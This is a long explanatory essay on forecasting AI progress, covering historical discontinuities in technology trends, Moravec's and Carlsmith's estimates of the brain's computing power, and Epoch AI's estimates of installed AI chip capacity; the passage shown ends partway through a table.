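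Before penicillin, doctors treated syphilis with a course of arsenic and bismuth that cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it, while early penicillin cured about 85 percent. But the older course was toxic and took about a year, compared with about eight days for penicillin, and perhaps only a quarter of patients finished it. Even this improvement is hard to call a jump, because the arsenic drug Salvarsan had already been a huge improvement in 1910 on mercury, which killed many of the people who took it.

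Penicillin might well have shown a jump on a different measure, the share of patients starting treatment who were cured. If only a quarter of patients finished the old treatment, it cured fewer than a quarter of those who started it, while penicillin cured most, though the cure rates may not be strictly comparable.

### What the large jumps had in common

Two of the ten events depended on new physics. Katja Grace, the lead author of AI Impacts' investigation, notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) that nuclear fuels typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers could not easily start with a weak bomb and improve it. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and the United States later built one with the force of only 10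 tons of TNT. But that weapon was also small, so its power per kilogram was still much closer to that of other nuclear weapons.

The other case is superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related one did so above 90 kelvin.

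Other jumps came from very large projects or very determined people. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to be about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Grace could find little reason for this size except that Brunel thought it would be good (*Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020). The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

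Jumps were also more common in measures that were not the main goal of the work. The Paris Gun fired shells about 42 kilometres into the air, but the German army's aim was to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. AI Impacts classed 16 of its measures as features of products, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures.

Finally, some jumps happened when a gradually improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. If the Wright brothers' first plane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Missiles followed the same pattern, because an unpowered projectile must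 travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that anyone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the researcher Rohin Shah's argument that "entirely new physics" gave people a reason to expect a jump in explosives, whereas he sees nothing equivalent in AI. Byrnes's undiscovered brain algorithm would be an equivalent if it exists. Several companies already run large AI projects after years of smaller ones, so a single project would have to be extraordinary to stand out as Brunel's ship did. AI developers have also hardly neglected usefulness, the measure that matters most.

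The threshold pattern fits AI best. Because AI skills are uneven, the first AI that can do a whole job may far outperform people at it, much as the first transatlantic plane far outpaced ships. But people who measure the right thing could see the threshold approaching, as they could with the missiles.

### From history to AI

AI Impacts chose its cases because they looked likely to contain jumps, so its figures are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one robust jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier pace. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who tried to survey technologies without selecting for jumps, got a rate of 24 percent. Shah argued that the starting estimate for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 percent.

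These percentages also depend on whether one counts years or progress. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large robust jump in any year, or about 1 percent over a decade, but such jumps supplied an average of 14 percent of all the progress in a trend. The 14 percent figure is more useful for asking whether the last stretch to human-level AI will come in a single jump, because that question concerns a given amount of progress, however long it takes. AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate "extremely low". By 2020 Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than she used to think, though still not very common.

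The choice of trend can matter as much as the choice of cases. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But earlier warships had grown in size along an even steeper curve, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Grace expected that further work might change one or two of the ten events, and would have been surprised if it changed the total by more than three.

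Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a ten-year jump. The better known one tracks error rates in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label pictures. Every entrant in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25 percent wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the current boom in AI, got only 16.4 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement equaled three to six years of progress, depending on how one converts error rates into progress. This is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth, because only two earlier contests define the trend.

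Changes in the rate of growth may be a bigger problem for the compute-doubling argument than jumps. Grace counted sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump, although she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Explosives are an extreme case. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace reports that the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, up from 4,500 times for Fat Man in 1945. That is about ten doublings in 15 years, or one every 18 months, compared with one every 500 years for chemical explosives.

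The rate of progress can also change without any jump. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year until shortly after the first jet-propelled cars appeared, and then by 164 miles per hour each year. No record was more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend. Still, using the old rate to predict when a car would reach 600 miles per hour would have given a date that was far off.

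### Who chooses the measure

Yudkowsky complains that people find smooth curves in hindsight. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but nobody would have known in advance to track this measure.

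A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, took the objection further, arguing that after any event somebody can find a measure, a group and a period that fit a straight line. The commenter's example was AlphaGo. Its progress would look continuous on a graph that showed only playing strength at Go, only inside DeepMind's London headquarters, and only for four of the 54 years in which people had worked on computer Go, but everybody outside the company saw a sudden leap.

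People can also find jumps by choosing what to measure. For a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

Defenders of gradual progress reply that progress should be judged by measures people cared about beforehand. Christiano expects smooth progress only in what people are trying to improve, and AI Impacts expects any ability that matters to show up in older, broader measures. This standard rules out measures invented afterward, whether they show smooth progress or jumps.

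The evidence for the reply is weaker than it first appears. Features of products did jump more often than measures of overall performance, but AI Impacts had only three measures of overall value. None of them jumped, and all were hard to quantify. The speed of crossing the Atlantic also jumped, even though people cared a great deal about it. The fastest passenger liner held a title, the Blue Riband, and the *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight.

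Using only measures that mattered in advance narrows the dispute over nuclear weapons but does not settle it, because people may have cared about several things beforehand. A finance ministry in 1940 would have looked at the cost of explosives, which did not jump in 1945. One commenter on Christiano's essay proposed measuring the time needed to destroy a target, since a single bomber could then do what had previously taken a whole campaign. Others replied that the early bombers were easy to shoot down and that the United States had few bombs.

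If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that steady trend lines often continue for another year or two. Even with a well-chosen measure, though, it can be hard to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a particular level, which is what people most want to know.

### Jumps in world output

People care about world output, which combines the effects of every technology. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) identifies the two prehistoric exceptions to Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, one clearer than the other.

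The clearer of the two is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, because output had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other doubling occurred over the previous 6,000 years, a period that includes the beginnings of farming and has very few data points. To pass the test, it would have had to follow a doubling that took 24,000 years or less, but at the growth rate just before it, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

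Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. AI Impacts does not count this as an exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

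## Estimating the computing power of the human brain

Even if AI progresses without large jumps, counting the remaining doublings of computing power requires an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work. Moravec picked a small part of the brain whose job engineers could already imitate, worked out how much computing the imitation took, and scaled that figure up to the whole brain.

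### Moravec's retina calculation

He picked the retina, the paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives a human retina about 100 million neurons, or nerve cells. About a million of them, the ganglion cells, send fibres down the optic nerve to the rest of the brain. Each ganglion cell covers one patch of the image and signals differences in brightness, either between neighbouring points or from one moment to the next. Moravec treated this as detecting one edge or one movement, which robot vision programs could also do. His calculation has four steps:

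1. A million ganglion cells make a million detections for each image.
2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so one image takes 10^8 instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 10^14 instructions per second.

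If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the answer is 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of what an H100 can do.

Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second comes to only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

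Moravec's earlier estimates were lower. In the early 1970s, he estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s, he estimated that the retina performs 10^9 operations per second, the same figure he used in 1998, and scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 for the whole brain. In the 1990s, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This change alone raised his estimate to 10^14.

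Moravec supported the 1998 figure with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 ordinary instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov's brain might plausibly be one thirtieth efficient at chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a brain ten times as powerful would fit the match just as well if its efficiency at chess were one in 300.

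Moravec also compared memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 10^14 bytes, or one byte for each instruction per second. Computers have kept roughly the same ratio throughout their history, which Moravec attributed to people configuring them to work at human speeds. The match is suggestive, but it depends on his guess that each synapse stores one byte.

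### What it means to match a brain

Two decades later, Joseph Carlsmith made a much longer attempt for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, spoke with more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. The computer only has to match the brain's performance, and need not be conscious or work anything like a brain.

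Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why he asked how much computing power would be "enough" rather than "equivalent". Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and have only one existing bridge to learn from. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, although a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. But you can't clearly answer how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge until you say what you want to know.

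A "brain-equivalent" computer could mean several things. It could mean the smallest computer that could do the brain's tasks by any method, which nobody can find just by studying a brain. It could also mean a computer that does those tasks in a brain-like way, but then the estimate depends enormously on how brain-like it must be. In their 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and 10^43 for one that tracks single molecules. A third meaning is the computing power of a system that engineers could actually find and train, which depends on how good their methods are. Finally, the term could assume that the brain has a speed rating like a computer's. Carlsmith thinks this either reduces to one of the first two meanings or raises new problems of its own.

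A computing budget that is only meant to be sufficient avoids these difficulties, but it gives only an upper limit on the computing power a machine needs. Christiano expected the limit to be fairly tight for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain does them almost as efficiently as possible and uses most of its resources on them. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

### Counting signals between neurons

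Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to its synapses, where each spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

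The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, then 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

Many earlier estimates used much higher firing rates, often around 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks the brain does not have enough energy for this. He cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 per second, they would use more than the whole body does.

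The simplest model uses one FLOP for each arriving spike, to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's running total. In real synapses, the effect of a spike rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure, to leave room for other complications. With 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

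The model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem cheap. But a synapse costs nothing in this model until a spike arrives, whereas the model may have to check every neuron a thousand times per second. The cost depends on how much detail the neuron model includes, as Carlsmith's figures show:

| Model of a single neuron | Cost of running it | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
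|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a cortical neuron | 10^7 FLOP per millisecond | 10^21 |
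| Detailed physical simulation of a cortical neuron | Very roughly 10^10 FLOP per millisecond | 10^24 |

Carlsmith uses the first model for his low estimate and the Hodgkin–Huxley model for his high one. He thinks many computational neuroscientists would consider even the Hodgkin–Huxley model unnecessarily detailed. Simple models have had some success. In one experiment, a simple model's predictions of how retinal ganglion cells would respond to a film had an 80 percent correlation with the cells' responses. The cells' responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 85 to 90 percent with each other. But researchers know what the retina is for and can control its input. For most of the brain, they don't know the function and can't control the input, so they can't tell which details matter.

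Learning requires further computation, because synapses change with experience. Some of these changes are so slow that modeling them should take little compute. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny outgrowths that receive signals from other neurons appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Training an artificial network by the usual method roughly doubles the compute needed to run it, and several of the experts expected learning in the brain to add about as much. Carlsmith again allows up to 100 FLOP per spike. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a cell. The brain has many more of these than synapses, so learning could require more compute than Carlsmith allows.

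Carlsmith expects the other ways brain cells communicate to add little to the computation required. Neurons release slow chemical messengers called neuropeptides, but by one estimate a nerve ending must fire about 400 times to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons but use only about 3 percent as much energy each. He is less sure about electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one cell to another. A model might have to update them a thousand times per second, in which case they would account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

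Carlsmith's overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His estimates for spikes, firing and learning each span roughly this range, but their agreement does not make the result more reliable because, by his own account, he did not analyse them independently. He started with one FLOP per spike and then noted how many complications he could cover by allowing 10 or 100 times as much.

### Why the count could be too low

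Counting FLOPs only for spikes keeps the estimate lower. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Some parts of the brain may need even finer timing, since neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds.

Single neurons may also compute more than the simple models allow. A neuron receives most of its signals through dendrites, branching fibres that can combine and transform signals before they reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and whose arguments prompted Carlsmith's project, thought the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation this processing can add.

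Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and computing the output from the total takes another 10, for a total of 1,010. Now suppose the inputs arrive on ten branches. Each branch uses 100 FLOP to add up its 100 inputs and 10 to transform the result, so the ten branches use 1,100. The cell body then uses 20 FLOP to add the ten results and compute the output. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only about 11 percent more than without the branches.

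However, this example counts computation for every input at every step. At one spike per second, only about one of the 1,000 inputs is active in each millisecond, so Carlsmith's lowest estimate allows about one FLOP for them. If the neuron had 100 branches and the model had to update each one every millisecond, the branches alone would take 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model requires 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, so the top of Carlsmith's range would still roughly cover this, but not a neuron with many more branches.

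The strongest evidence for a much higher figure came from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the simulation, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

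Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. It was one unpublished study at the time, the researchers thought a smaller network might work, and they were trying to predict individual spikes very precisely. A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing, like a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's computing power more directly by trying to teach a living neuron a task their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that neurons are far more powerful than the simple models assume. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

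Carlsmith lists several more reasons the figure might be too low, but they are not independent. If neuroscientists are right to simplify dendrites, they are probably also right to simplify synapses.

### Why the count could be too high

Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive. One is that neurons are noisy, so the brain may average over many of them to get a signal as steady as one reliable part would give. In recordings from living brains, about ten variables can often describe the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons. A digital computer doesn't have this noise and might need to track only those ten variables.

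The mechanistic method gives far too high an answer when applied to a computer. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Somebody who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way, although nobody knows whether synapses resemble transistors in this respect. If the model of the brain left out something essential, the estimate would be too low instead.

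The brain also evolved under limits that engineers can avoid. It had to fit inside a skull, run on little energy, grow from instructions in a small genome and consist of slow, unreliable cells. Each change had to build on an existing design. Some of the brain's complexity may exist only to cope with these limits.

Carlsmith does not subtract the cerebellum from his estimate of the brain's computing power, because the estimate has to cover every task a brain can do, including calligraphy and neurosurgery, and people without a cerebellum often have trouble with movement. Some of them reportedly have nearly normal intelligence, even though the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 80 percent of all neurons. But it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass, so leaving it out may lower the estimate less than its share of neurons suggests.

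Experts disagree partly because some accept simple models until somebody proves that a complication matters, while others assume that all the biology matters until somebody proves that a simplification works. Current evidence is not enough to prove either. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, though a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

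### Scaling up from artificial vision

Carlsmith's functional method, like Moravec's calculation, takes a part of the brain that machines can imitate and scales up the computing power needed for the imitation to the whole brain.

Moravec's figure for the retina leaves out much of what a retina does. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different levels of light and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent neural networks predict the spikes of ganglion cells directly. Carlsmith estimates that one such network, trained on salamander cells, would need about 10^13 FLOP/s to cover a million ganglion cells, and that another, trained on primate cells, would need about 10^14. These estimates are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

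The next step is to scale up from the retina to the whole brain, and the scaling factor depends on the measure used. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Sandberg objected to Moravec's use of volume because the two tissues have different structures, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. The volume ratio is also uncertain. Sarpeshkar's measurements give the retina a volume of about 0.4 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large and would reduce Moravec's estimate to about 4 × 10^12.

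Across all these scaling methods, Moravec's retina figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, and the neural networks imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence, because the networks are probably wasteful. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on a black-and-white image 50 pixels wide. A standard image classifier can process ten much larger colour images per second with half as much compute, and it also identifies what is in them.

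Carlsmith uses a classifier of this kind, called EfficientNet-B2, for a separate estimate based on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The classifier sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person and needs 10^9 FLOP for each picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. But people recognise more kinds of object and make fewer mistakes with unfamiliar pictures. Carlsmith's middle estimate is that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He supposes that this task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the whole brain. Dividing by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

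Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". He compares asking what share of the visual cortex classifies images to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so that share may not be a meaningful quantity.

### The energy limit

Physics provides a possible upper limit on the brain's computing power that depends less on how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

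Converting bits into FLOP takes two further assumptions: that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that a computer can reproduce such an operation with about one FLOP. If both are true, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain.

The upper limit is lower if the brain's operations resemble those of ordinary computers. A computer that combines two 8-bit numbers into one and discards the originals erases at least 8 bits, which would limit the brain to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

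In theory, though, a computer can avoid erasing almost any information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, it could perform far more operations than the calculation allows. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about this thought it very unlikely, because such a machine would have to waste almost no energy, and the brain wastes a lot. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

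Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that arguments like this depend on how wasteful the brain's cells are and hardly use Landauer's principle. He finds them persuasive, but they do not establish a strict physical limit.

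### Traffic between neurons

Carlsmith's communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information between its parts. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 chip moves 10^12 bytes per second over short distances and 3 × 10^11 over long ones. If evolution was about as good at designing for calculation as for communication, the brain should calculate no faster than the chip, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s.

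Comparing memory gives a very different estimate. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's computing power using a supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark measures how many links a machine follows each second as it searches a large network of points and links, a unit called traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts treats neurons as points, synapses as links, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain scores 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in 2014 scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

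The comparison assumes that following a link is about as demanding as passing on a spike. It also doesn't account for differences between the networks. For example, points in the test have about 32 links each, while neurons have thousands. AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little.

Eight top supercomputers each performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. Carlsmith reports that applying this ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts's measure starts from the same count of synapses and spikes as the mechanistic method, although AI Impacts presents it as a fairly independent check on estimates of computation. It gives a higher result mainly because it uses 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of Carlsmith's 1 to 100. The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS reflects how engineers built a few supercomputers, and it has changed as chips have changed.

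### Carlsmith's conclusion

In his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. The lower figure is about the speed of one H100, though a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

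These probabilities are personal judgements, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He could also believe both statements and still give a chance of about 40 percent that the true requirement lies between 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s, a million-fold range.

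## Measuring the computing power of installed AI chips

The compute-doubling argument needs an estimate of the brain's computing power and an estimate of how many H100s, or chips of equal power, the world has. No government or industry body publishes a count of these chips. The most detailed estimate comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covers the five largest designers of specialised AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

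### From company accounts to chips

These companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's researchers mostly estimate the number from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the method. For Nvidia, the researchers start with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing. They use managers' comments to investors to split it among chip models, then divide each model's share by its estimated price. For example, $14 billion of revenue at $28,000 per chip means 500,000 chips.

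The researchers could check their result against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. The researchers' model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, which was slightly high, and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips, which was about 15 percent low.

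Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking equipment in its 2024 financial year, and about two-thirds of that came from custom chips. After subtracting roughly $1 billion that Meta paid, the researchers attribute $7–7.5 billion of the custom-chip revenue to Google. They estimate the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the manufacturing costs.

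There is less evidence for Amazon. Two data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic held about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips in January 2026. The researchers guess that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, which would put the total at 2.5 million. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' estimates.

Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats most of the calculations many times, each time drawing prices, profit margins and other inputs at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median and a range that contains 90 percent of the results. For example, it estimates that Nvidia shipped about 650,000 H100s and H200s in the second quarter of 2024, with a range of 550,000 to 760,000. Most ranges are wider, from about two-thirds of the median to one and a half times the median.

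Assumptions about which chip models a company bought can matter more than how many it bought. In January 2026 the researchers concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than they had thought. This raised their estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36 percent, although the estimated number of chips rose by only 5 percent. But an error of a factor of 1.5 in the world total would change the count of doublings by only 0.6, or about five months of growth at the recent rate.

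The database leaves out smaller chip designers and chips sold before 2022, and it does not subtract retired chips. This has little effect on the total because most of the world's AI computing power comes from chips less than two years old.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

Epoch AI adds up different chips by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit numbers, a short format that AI developers now use widely. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on these numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

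A chip usually works half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Since most chips slow down by the same factor, the format hardly affects the total in H100-equivalents, but it does affect the total in FLOP/s. Twenty million H100-equivalents can perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second on 8-bit numbers but only 2 × 10^22 on 16-bit numbers. Changing the format can therefore shift a comparison between machines and brains by one doubling. The totals that follow use 16-bit numbers.

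### The total so far

Epoch AI put total global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By May, it had a fuller estimate in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which gives about 16 million for chips sold by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, for chips sold by the end of that year.

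Not all of those chips were running, because buyers need time to install them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it later cut this to weeks. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation typically took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported the newest growth figure in November 2026: computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026, or roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Sales in 2026 make this projection plausible. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, about half as much as all five designers combined sold in the last quarter of 2025.

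For comparison, AI Impacts (2016) estimated that all the world's computers could perform between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. The group guessed that people had spent between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on hardware that year, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s. It assumed that hardware lasts three years, so it tripled the computing power bought that year to get the upper figure. It chose the lower figure because Hilbert and López had found in an earlier inventory that the world already had about that much computing power in 2007.

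The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform 13 to 100 times as many operations per second as all the world's computers combined could in 2015. This range overstates the difference, because computers in 2015 usually worked with longer numbers. At 32-bit precision, the AI chips would be at most half as fast. AI Impacts has also warned that its page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015, so the comparison is only rough.

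### Why the growth rate is falling

Epoch AI reports that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a range of six to eight months for the doubling time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

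The first figure is a stock, the computing power of all chips sold so far, and the second is a flow, the computing power of chips sold each quarter. A stock can grow faster than the flow for a while if it starts small. When the AI boom began, the world had few AI chips, so each year's sales were several times as large as everything sold before.

The two figures also cover different periods. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the group calculated the 3.3-fold rate by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. That trend includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. The 2.5-fold rate excludes that year.

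This table adds up chip sales to show how the installed stock grows, with all amounts in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures up to 2025 follow from Epoch AI's estimates, and those for 2026 and 2027 assume that annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year.

| Year | Sold during the year | Total at the end of the year | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | |
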